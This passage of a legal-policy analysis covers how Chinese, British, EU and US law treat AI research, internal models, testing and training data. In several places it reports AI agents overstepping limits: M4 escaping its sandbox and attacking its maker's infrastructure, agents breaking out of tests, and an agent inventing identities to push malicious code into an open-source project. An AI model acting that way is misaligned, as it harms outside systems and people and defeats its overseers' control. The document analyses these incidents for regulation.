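- models, applications and systems that can sway public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health

China Electronics News reports that provincial or national authorities appoint the experts, who have 30 days to examine whether the first decision was compliant and reasonable. Follow-up reviews take place at least every six months. The company's committee makes the final decision but must base it on the experts' opinion.

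Hacking, biological weapons and automated AI research are missing from the list. The last item is the most likely to cover a hacking agent, since the Chinese word for safety, 安全, also means security, and such an agent is autonomous. But its phrase "decision-making systems" sounds more like software that drives a car or runs a chemical plant. A model that advises people on altering viruses might not fit the item, because the danger would come from its knowledge rather than from autonomy. The two ministries that keep the list can add an item, which could settle these doubts.

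A waiver in Article 26 weakens the second review further. The expert review may not be needed if other rules already require the work to be filed or approved and include ethics among the conditions. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it risks replacing a check before development with one at launch, because the filing rules for generative AI apply to public services. A company could argue at the start of a project that it will file later and therefore needs no expert review now. It could not use the waiver this way for a model it intends to keep internal, since that model will never go through filing. Unusually, then, the internal model faces the stricter rule, provided it is on the list.

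Enforcement is less certain than the procedure. The measures set no fines themselves and refer to penalties in other laws, including those on data security, personal information and scientific progress. A company also chooses its own committee, whose members may find it hard to stop a project their employer has already paid for. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the ministry began a pilot in selected provinces in May to work out how to carry out the reviews. The ethical risks it mentions are algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence. An earlier draft suggests similar priorities. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* says the committees' job under that draft was to confirm that technology does not endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party.

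### The Cybersecurity Law

Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, brought AI into one of China's basic internet laws for the first time. The new article commits the state to supporting basic research, algorithms, training data and computing power, and to improving ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It places no duties on developers, so a regulator would need another rule to demand a test or a report.

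The older parts of the law may matter more to a laboratory. They require network operators to secure their systems and prepare for incidents, and they forbid breaking into other people's networks. These rules apply even if a company doesn't offer AI to the public. If a Chinese company's test agent attacked an outside platform, as OpenAI's agents did, the authorities could investigate under general cybersecurity law. They might still have to decide how to treat an intrusion that nobody intended, as under the American hacking statute.

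### A general AI law by 2027 or later

China had no national law dedicated to AI in early November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The government is preparing one. Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) quotes the legislative plans that the State Council, China's cabinet, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress published in May. The State Council wants to speed up "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee, which would have to adopt most of it, says only that it will consider a bill when circumstances allow.

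On 3 November an official of the state planning agency repeated the promise of faster legislation and said that China would set safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI. Taken literally, that includes training and internal use. Three days later the Standing Committee ended its session by adopting several laws and ratifying an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, but Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) lists no AI law among the committee's decisions. In *2026*, a post on a blog of translations from Chinese, Cowhig (2026) expects the legislature to discuss a draft in 2027 and enact it that year or in 2028.

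Scholars have written their own draft AI laws, which have no legal force. Cowhig names three current ones: version 4.0 of a Model Law, version 2.0 of a proposal from Zhejiang University and version 1.1 of a basic law from Nanjing University.

The first version of the Model Law, from 2023, would have required a permit to develop or provide any AI on a "negative list" of risky kinds. This requirement would have applied much earlier than the Interim Measures do, so a company would have gained little by keeping a listed model secret. Version 2.0 of the Zhejiang proposal, released on 7 November 2026, instead concentrates on AI agents that act for someone else, according to Cowhig's translation of a news report. Anyone providing or deploying such an agent would have to let the person it acts for set the task, the limits of its authority and an end date. The agent would not be allowed to widen its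 authority by reinterpreting the task or using other tools.

That last rule closely describes the behaviour of the agents that broke out of their tests, although it was written for agents that order meals and transfer money. Whether it would apply in a laboratory depends on what "deploy" means. A company whose agent writes code for its engineers could be deploying it on its own behalf, but a company that is only testing the agent has a stronger argument that the rule does not apply.

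### Guidance and company policies

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) deals with frontier risks more directly than any other Chinese document. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published it on 14 September under the guidance of the internet regulator. The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and that people may be unable to foresee or control where this leads. It also describes a leap in automated cyberattacks. The framework has separate guidelines for research and development and an appendix on managing the risks of agents, so its advice starts well before the public launch that triggers the Interim Measures.

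The framework is not binding. In *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, a state television report (陈, 2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a yardstick that regulators can use when they supervise companies. A Chinese company would be unwise to ignore the framework, because the office that registers its products can use it. But the pressure is greatest when the company needs a registration, and a laboratory with no product to launch has less reason to worry.

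Companies have also begun to set rules for themselves. According to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risk in early December, with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax, another developer, withheld some of its new M4 model's abilities from the public version. SB 53 obliges a developer to follow its own published policy, but the Interim Measures and the ethics rules don't, so DeepSeek could drop its policy without violating them.

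MiniMax's disclosures about M4 make the model a good test of the Chinese rules. During evaluation and reinforcement learning, M4 broke modern encryption schemes that had no publicly reported breaks. It also combined software flaws to escape its sandbox, gain higher privileges on an outside host and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax then strengthened its defences. All of this happened at the stage that Article 2 exempts. MiniMax plans to provide the withheld abilities separately to a limited set of research institutions in China. That is a responsible way to handle them, but those institutions are hardly "the public", so the Interim Measures may never cover the most dangerous version of M4, although they will cover the version without those abilities.

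### What the state can see without published duties

The lack of rules before public release may matter less in China, because the state has other ways to find out what a laboratory is doing. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to assist the police and the state security services. Many research institutes belong to the state, and a private company needs the regulator's goodwill to launch its next product. The ethics rules also require organisations to enter their committees and any work on the expert-review list in a national database and report on them every year. If the government wanted to learn about a particular internal model, it would probably succeed faster than California could with the powers in SB 53.

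But officials can only collect information that exists, and a company with no duty to test for hacking ability may have no results to hand over. An official trained to check answers for political content may also not know which results to ask for. Local governments are a doubtful safeguard, because many of those that would organise the expert reviews also want to attract AI companies to their provinces. Informal power also depends on what the government wants at the time. A state in a technological race may learn that a model is dangerous and decide to use it. Outsiders, including other governments that might want to agree on limits with China, can't check what officials have asked for or what they did with the answer.

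In the M4 case, the authorities may well have known about the sandbox escape before MiniMax disclosed it, but the Interim Measures did not require the company to tell them. The ethics rules would have required outside experts only if someone had judged in advance that M4 belonged on a particular list, and that list does not mention hacking.

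## United Kingdom: voluntary testing and no frontier AI law

Britain has no frontier AI law, so it doesn't need a research exemption from one. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee confirmed in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the country "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". A company in London can train a model of any size, use it internally and then sell it without being subject to any safety duty written for frontier AI.

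General law still applies to AI. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in February that equality and data protection law treat AI like any other statistical method, according to the transcript in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Narayan said that regulators mostly check compliance after release. When asked which regulators could block a system before release, Narayan could name only the conditions on automated decision-making in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Those conditions may help someone whose loan application was rejected by a computer, but they have little relevance to a model that can hack but has no customers. The research provisions in British copyright and data protection law also concern the data that goes into a model, not what the model can do.

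### The promised AI bill

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Those requirements could have applied well before release. According to a 2025 brief by the campaign group ControlAI, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said Labour would make companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory, and the government promised to make the AI Security Institute, its testing body, a statutory one. The government has done neither. By July 2026 Narayan was describing legislation as "secondary to the outcome that we want", in evidence recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

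The break-outs that summer put the bill back on Parliament's agenda. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the attack on Hugging Face, and what rules there were on reporting such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Its chair, Alex Sobel, wanted protections that cover the whole supply chain and life cycle of AI. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties on developers as well as deployers. The committee's main concern is harm to individual rights, such as discrimination, so a bill based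 on its recommendations might cover development but include little on hacking or biological weapons.

The business committee's November report addresses the problem more directly. It lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including weak controls on training, containment and internal use before release. Its remedies include a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Such a duty is attractive because it needs no trigger like "placing on the market", since a company could breach it by running a careless test.

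Prime Minister Andy Burnham has chosen to start abroad. On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
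- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham indicated that these international principles should come before a British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). The promised bill therefore had no date in early December.

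There is a good argument for this order. American and Chinese firms develop most of the strongest models, the business committee accepts that those firms are beyond Britain's jurisdiction, and both countries belong to the G20. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Britain could regulate work done there, or set conditions for selling models to British customers, without waiting for other countries. The announcement also leaves open when in a model's life the guardrails would begin to apply. Burnham has said he fears AI that improves itself without human direction, which would happen inside a company, so a compact that covered only released models would not address it.

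### What the AI Security Institute can test

The AI Security Institute currently does work that a regulator might otherwise do. The government founded it in 2023, and companies voluntarily let it test their models before and after release. It had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A minister told the Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

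Little is public about the terms. When an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had all provided their latest models before release, Narayan declined to say, citing commercial and security sensitivities, and promised only that the institute would publish results where it could (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In July Narayan did say that the institute had evaluated all the recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, replied that the testing window was so short that the institute had been unable to verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5 and had only interim results on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed this and offered the committee more detail. Both could be right, since a tester can examine a model thoroughly and still not see the version or safeguards that customers eventually get.

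The institute can get more access to a model than a customer would. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes tests in late July for which the institute switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and let the agents use the internet, to measure their full ability. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions. Agents running on Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented online identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve the code. The attempt failed, and the institute found no real-world harm. Government testers evidently have the same problem containing agents as the companies do, and Britain has no frontier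 AI law that would require either of them to solve it.

Nobody outside the government and the companies can tell whether the AI Security Institute sees models meant only for internal use. Ministers talk about "pre-deployment" access, meaning access before public release. Company staff may already have been using a model for weeks by then, and a company that never plans to release a model may have no reason to offer it for testing. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. It proposes that the institute work with companies on best practice, which could later inform technical standards, and says the institute "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

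### When a company refuses

A company that refuses access breaks no law. The institute can't demand a model, and no minister can delay its release. "We cannot stop those models," Narayan told the business committee in July. Publicity is also a weak sanction. Professional Security's *MPs on AI* reports that, before the 2024 election, MPs asked the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models for testing. The government can't do this while it refuses to say which models it has received.

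The arrangement failed in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, names Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. A US official explained that "they're American companies". In October the Trump administration reportedly dropped the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026), so companies may share models early again, but Britain had no say in either decision.

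Narayan defends the voluntary system on the grounds that it works. As far as the minister knows, no country outside the United States has a statute that gives it access to models before release. He says Britain is the only one that gets such access at all from the three leading Western developers, and that they provide it because the institute is good at testing. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* favours a narrow bill on frontier safety but would keep the testing body out of regulation so that companies continue to trust it. ControlAI would make the testing body the regulator.

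The events of September weakened Narayan's argument, because the institute was as good at testing that month as in any other. But a statute might not have given the institute access to the models. It would have left the companies facing conflicting demands from two governments, and they might have delayed their British launches. A statute could have stopped them from selling untested models in Britain, but not from using those models internally in California.

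### Testing models for child abuse images

British law also has the opposite problem, because it forbids some dangerous tests that would make models safer. To find out whether its image model can produce child sexual abuse material, a developer has to try to make some, and the tester may have committed a crime if the attempt succeeds. A minister told the Lords in November 2025 that developers and safety organisations faced "significant legal jeopardy from testing", as Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records. CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems* (2025) cites figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, one of the few bodies permitted to search for such material, showing that the amount of AI-generated abuse material had doubled in a year.

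The government's answer was an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies*, lists two new clauses, one titled "Obscenity etc offences: technology testing defence" and another defining which offences the defence covers. The minister described the measure to the Lords as "a defence for authorised persons to test and investigate technologies". It extends to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Greenberg reports in *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery* that technology companies and child protection charities can become authorised testers and may examine a model before its release.

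The main safeguard is that a British tester needs authorisation, so someone who collects abuse images can't escape conviction merely by calling it research. Under Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act, by contrast, a developer decides for itself that its work is scientific research and defends that decision later if someone challenges it. The British defence permits testing but doesn't require any company to do it.

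The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of it took effect. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) dates the first commencement regulations to 29 June, and Datalaw's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 new offences* warns that many of the offences have not yet been commenced. It is not clear that ministers have brought the testing defence into force. Testers face the old legal risk until the defence is in force and they have authorisation.

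The same law contains Britain's only AI offence that applies to development itself. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" child abuse images. The offence applies even if nobody releases or uses the tool. The EU's new ban on such systems, in contrast, leaves developers free to build the technical ability. An ordinary image model is probably outside the British offence, because its developer did not make it for that use. A tester who fine-tunes a model to find out how easily its safeguards can be removed is at greater legal risk, because they have arguably adapted it for that use.

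Section 72 has its own defences for people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime, for the intelligence agencies, and for the communications regulator Ofcom and those who assist it. Defendants have to prove that they qualify. A charity could plausibly argue that it was preventing crime. A company checking its own product could argue the same, though it might find a jury harder to persuade. If the testing defence covers this offence, neither would need to make that argument if it had been authorised in advance. In August 2026 the official legislation website still listed section 72 as not in force.

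### Security research and the Computer Misuse Act

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime and has no defence for good-faith research. A researcher who suspects that a hospital's booking system leaks patient records can't legally check without the hospital's permission. According to The Record, the Home Office invites outsiders to report flaws in its systems but warns them not to "break any applicable law or regulations", which a careful researcher could reasonably take as a reason not to look for flaws.

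Campaigners have sought a defence for researchers under the Computer Misuse Act since at least January 2020, according to Computer Weekly's timeline. They greeted a government pledge in December 2025 as the biggest step towards reform in decades. Two months later the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said only that the government was still reviewing the Act and considering how to support legitimate researchers (Parallel Parliament's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* (2026)). That month the opposition proposed a clause requiring ministers to review the need for a defence within a year of a new cybersecurity law (TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026)). On 21 May Jarvis promised a statutory defence for researchers who meet "certain safeguards", according to *The Computer Misuse Act fix that isn't* on the practitioners' blog Steelwise.

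The defence remains a proposal with no settled wording, and who could rely on it depends on which design Parliament chooses. One suggested amendment would change the definition of unauthorised access to exclude access by people who reasonably believe that the system's owner would have consented. Anyone could use that defence, including a hobbyist or an AI company whose agents look for flaws in other people's software. Jarvis's version would protect only those who satisfy conditions that the government sets. Steelwise complains that this version is so narrow it will help almost no one. That may prove right, but some narrowness is hard to avoid because malicious hackers could also claim to be testing security.

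Like the American hacking statute, the Act would probably not apply to the staff of a laboratory whose agent broke out of a test and into another company's servers, because its basic offence requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised. But a researcher who deliberately used the same agent to find a security flaw in those servers, and then warned the company, could be prosecuted. The proposed defence would help the researcher but would still leave the laboratory with no specific duty to contain its agents.

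## Data and copyright exceptions used for AI training

Before training a model, a developer has to copy a huge amount of text, images or other data, much of it copyrighted or personal. Copyright and privacy law therefore apply earlier in a model's life than almost any AI safety rule, even if the developer never releases the model. These laws have their own research exemptions, known as data-use exceptions, which European courts have tested most fully in a dispute over one photograph.

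### Kneschke v LAION

LAION is a non-profit association in Hamburg that publishes free datasets for machine learning. In the second half of 2021 it gathered the material for LAION-5B, a table of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. LAION started from an American list of links and captions, downloaded the images and used software to check whether each caption matched its image. It discarded the poor matches and published the links and captions of the rest. The dataset contains no images, but anyone can use the links to fetch them, and the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained it on parts of the dataset.

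One of the downloads was a watermarked preview of a picture by Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer from Berlin. It came from the website of a picture agency whose terms prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke sued for an injunction. LAION admitted copying the picture but relied on the exceptions in German copyright law.

The Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024 because the exception for scientific research permitted the copying. The court thought it enough that building the dataset aimed at later knowledge, even if it may produce none in itself. LAION gave the dataset away, so its purpose was not commercial, and the court considered it irrelevant that companies also trained on the data. The court doubted that LAION could have used the general exception, open to everyone, because the agency's terms probably counted as a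 valid refusal.

On 10 December 2025 the appeal court, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, went further in LAION's favour. According to its announcement, *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), LAION could rely on both exceptions. A refusal has to be machine-readable, and the agency had written its terms in ordinary English. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* explains that software would have had to interpret the text, which the court thought software could not do in 2021. The lower court had suspected that it could, since LAION's own software was already comparing captions with pictures. Today's language models read such terms easily, so the same sentence might well be a valid refusal now.

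The case then went to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026, according to the court announcement in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). On 9 September, Preiss's *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026) reported that the judges were poised to send the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice, including questions about the research exemption. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of their decision.

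### Who counts as a research organisation

Both German exceptions implement the EU's 2019 copyright directive. The directive permits "text and data mining", the automated analysis of digital material to find information such as patterns and correlations.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations, and heritage institutions such as libraries and museums | Anyone, including companies |
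| Purpose | Scientific research | Any |
| Access | Must be lawful | Must be lawful |
| Can the owner refuse? | No, not even by contract | Yes, in machine-readable form if the work is online |
| Keeping the copies | As long as the research needs them, including for checking results | As long as the mining needs them |

A research organisation is a university, an institute or another body whose main goal is research, or education that includes research. It must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. A company laboratory does not qualify, though it could claim the exemption in Article 2(6) of the AI Act. Article 3 therefore depends on the type of institution as well as on how the data is used.

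Companies can usually rely on Article 4 for AI training. In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice, considered training in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. He advised the judges not to answer the questions about training because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) nevertheless goes through the arguments. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), he concluded that Article 4 usually covers training, but that developers may not take material from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. The court often follows such opinions but doesn't have to.

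A Munich court took a different view in November 2025, in a case that the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI. It accepted that the exception covers copies a developer makes while assembling training data, but ruled that it does not cover song lyrics that a model memorises during training. The two views could be reconciled by treating memorising a work separately from learning patterns from it.

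Article 3 matters most when copyright owners refuse to allow text and data mining of their works. As more publishers add machine-readable refusals to their websites, companies have more to gain from using data that a non-profit has prepared.

### Can a company borrow research status?

Critics call this arrangement "data laundering". In *AI Data Laundering*, Andy Baio (2022) argued that technology companies were using academics and non-profits to collect data and train models, which the companies could then put in commercial products with less legal risk. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, had helped fund LAION's work.

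The directive guards against this by denying Article 3 to a body if a company has decisive influence over it and also gets preferential access to its results. Kneschke tried to show both. LAION members worked for AI companies, and in a 2021 chat a co-founder had apparently agreed to give one company early access to a smaller dataset in return for $5,000. The Regional Court found that neither jobs nor a donation proved decisive influence, and that the members' jobs were at other companies. Kneschke had the burden of proof under German law, although an association holds most of the evidence about who controls it.

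The test is easy to avoid because it is met only when a company has both influence and preferential access. A company can pay for early access if it doesn't control the non-profit, or control the non-profit if everyone gets the results at the same time. According to Hogan Lovells, the appeal court accepted that open publication inevitably benefits companies too.

This is easier to defend under copyright law than the word "laundering" suggests. A company that follows LAION's links makes its own copies of the pictures and needs its own exception for them, because LAION's legal status doesn't cover those copies. Using the dataset saves the company the work of finding the images and matching them to text.

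The result may be different if a university trains a model under Article 3 and publishes the weights. A company that downloads them gets everything the model has learned without copying any photographs, unless the model has memorised some. The directive has no rule on this, whereas New York's 2025 bill tried to address universities giving finished models to companies.

### Privacy law and commercial research

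The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) relaxes several rules for scientific research. Organisations normally may not reuse personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one they collected it for, but the GDPR treats research as compatible with the original purpose. It also lets researchers keep data longer and limits people's right to have their data erased if erasure would seriously impair the research. In return, researchers must take precautions, such as replacing names with codes where the work allows it.

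Suppose the maker of a fitness app wants to train a model that predicts heart disease from its users' records. If the project is scientific research, the company doesn't have to show that this use is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the records. It still needs a legal basis, and a further justification because the records concern health. The regulation doesn't define research, and only the recital favours a broad reading.

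In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a definition of research in its digital omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws. William Fry's *Insights From The EU Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) describes the package as an attempt to reduce barriers to innovation. The definition would include technological development, and research could qualify even if it also served a commercial interest, but it would have to aim at increasing society's knowledge and wellbeing and follow the ethical standards of its field. A separate proposal would have confirmed that companies can train AI on personal data on the basis of their "legitimate interests", subject to safeguards. That would be more useful to most developers, because it applies whether or not they are doing research.

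The EU's data protection authorities welcomed a common definition, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. But the member states' draft dropped it, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights group that approved of the change. That draft was the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that the AI half of the package had a provisional deal and that the two halves had diverged sharply. The wider definition was still a proposal at that point. The AI half has since become law.

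Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 already defines scientific research as any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, "whether carried out as a commercial or non-commercial activity". The House of Lords voted to add a public-interest test, but the Commons removed it, so the final Act requires one only for public health studies. A company that studies how models learn could probably call its work scientific research, even if it intends to profit from the results, but a company that fine-tunes a model to sell more advertising would struggle to do so.

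### British copyright law

British copyright law is much stricter. Section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 lets people with lawful access to a work copy it for computer analysis, but only for non-commercial research. They may not pass the copy on without permission or use it for anything else. A biotechnology firm training a commercial model can therefore count as doing scientific research under data protection law when it reuses patients' records, but it can't rely on section 29A to copy journal articles for the same model.

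In late 2024 the UK government wanted to let AI developers train on protected works unless the owners opted out. The creative industries overwhelmingly rejected this, according to SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright* (2026). The consultation drew 11,520 responses, and the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the government concluded in its March 2026 report that it was too early to legislate. A broad text and data mining exception is no longer the government's preferred option (Slaughter and May, *UK government opts out of its (previously) preferred proposal on copyright*). Shortly before the report, a House of Lords committee also rejected a commercial exception (Mondaq, *UK government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed*). DLA Piper (2026) points out that the report doesn't settle whether training infringes copyright.

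Britain's strict rule has had a limited effect because developers can train a model elsewhere and still offer it to British customers. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court ruled that the finished model was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store Getty's pictures.

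### Fair use and product research in the United States

The United States has no statutory exception for data mining. Courts instead decide whether copying is fair use by weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the work's market. The statute lists research as an example of a fair purpose, but neither a research purpose nor a profit motive decides a case on its own.

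Three district court rulings from 2025 show how much fair use depends on the facts of each case. In February, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had copied Thomson Reuters' summaries of court decisions to build a competing legal search tool. In June, Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library from more than seven million pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had brought too little evidence of market harm, but he warned that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases.

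None of these rulings depended on whether the defendant had released a model. Alsup treated the pirated library as a wrong in itself, regardless of what Anthropic later did with the books. Copyright liability can therefore arise before a model is released, unlike liability under most AI safety law. The settlement was 1,500 times the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53.

State privacy laws are more permissive. Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act does not restrict companies from using data to "conduct internal research to develop, improve, or repair products, services, or technology". Many other states have copied the wording. The use must still be necessary and proportionate, and the company has to show that the clause applies. A developer could argue that training its next model on customers' conversations is internal research to improve a product, but a regulator might reply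 that training on every conversation is not proportionate.

Virginia's law has a separate clause for scientific research in the public interest, which requires an ethics board or similar independent body to approve and monitor the project. A university team studying disease therefore needs outside approval that a company improving its product does not. The usual arguments for research exemptions would support the reverse. Connecticut has since added a modest check by requiring companies to tell people whether they use personal data to train large language models.

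Federal regulators can also order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition models that it had built from users' photographs without proper consent. A similar order could remove a dangerous model, but only if its developer happened to have obtained the data unlawfully.

### Chinese training data

China has no general copyright exception for AI training. Its Copyright Law lets researchers make a small number of copies of published works for scientific research, provided they don't publish the copies. This exception is hard to apply to a dataset of billions of items. Only other laws and administrative regulations can add to the law's list of permitted uses, so Chinese courts have less room than American courts to approve a new kind of copying.

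China's Personal Information Protection Law does not include research or legitimate interests among its legal bases for using personal information. A laboratory therefore usually needs consent, unless another listed ground applies. It can use information that people have made public, but only within a reasonable scope and only if they do not object. If the use would seriously affect them, it needs their consent. Fines for serious violations can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

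Unlike the Interim Measures, these laws have no exemption for unreleased models, so a Chinese company that trains a hacking agent only for its own use still needs a lawful basis for every personal message in the training data. This requirement is difficult to enforce because outsiders rarely know what data a company used to train an internal model.

### What the exceptions have to do with danger

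A data-use exception concerns only the use of data, so a dataset's lawfulness doesn't determine whether the dataset, or a model trained on it, is safe. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024. A month later the Hamburg court ruled that creating the dataset had been lawful scientific research. The court was deciding a photographer's copyright claim, to which the abuse images were irrelevant, so it did not judge whether the dataset was safe.

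The mismatch is greatest with pathogen data. A laboratory might train a model on measurements of how mutations change a flu virus's ability to spread. The virus's genome is neither a creative work nor personal data, so the laboratory may not need an exception. Copyright may protect the articles that describe the experiments, and EU law also protects some databases, but Articles 3 and 4 apply to these on the same terms as to stock photographs. The use of the flu measurements might never come before a court, even though the dispute over Kneschke's preview picture has come before three.

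Controlling data could still be a good way to control danger, because a biological model's abilities depend heavily on its training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Access controls would be stricter for types of data that could do more to help a model acquire worrying abilities. More than 100 researchers had endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a companion article in *Science*, recommends that governments and research funders restrict only a narrow set of pathogen data, leave almost everything else open and review the restrictions regularly.

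Some developers already leave out such data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. But Jassi Pannu, one of the researchers behind the proposal, explains in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that developers have to guess which data are risky because there is no expert-backed guidance. Outsiders can also take a published model and train it further on the excluded data. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black et al., 2025) reports that Evo 2 became better at predicting human viruses it had not seen after further training on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. Leaving data out of one model therefore achieves little if anyone can still download the data. Pannu wants legitimate researchers to have access but opposes "posting it anonymously on the internet".

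Restricting access to data could be very harmful in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a scientist who admires the proposal, examines how it would have worked early in the outbreak. Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and vaccine designers started work within days. A committee that took a month to check each applicant would have done real harm. Automatic approval for known laboratories would reduce the delay, but it would favour well-connected institutions.

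The proposal may also conflict with EU copyright law. Article 3 gives nobody a right of access, so a repository can turn applicants away. But once a research organisation has lawful access, the directive makes any contract term that forbids mining unenforceable. A repository might let virologists read a dangerous dataset on condition that they don't train models on it. If copyright or database rights protect the dataset, a university could argue that the condition is void. Governments could avoid this problem by putting the restriction in biosecurity legislation instead of contracts.

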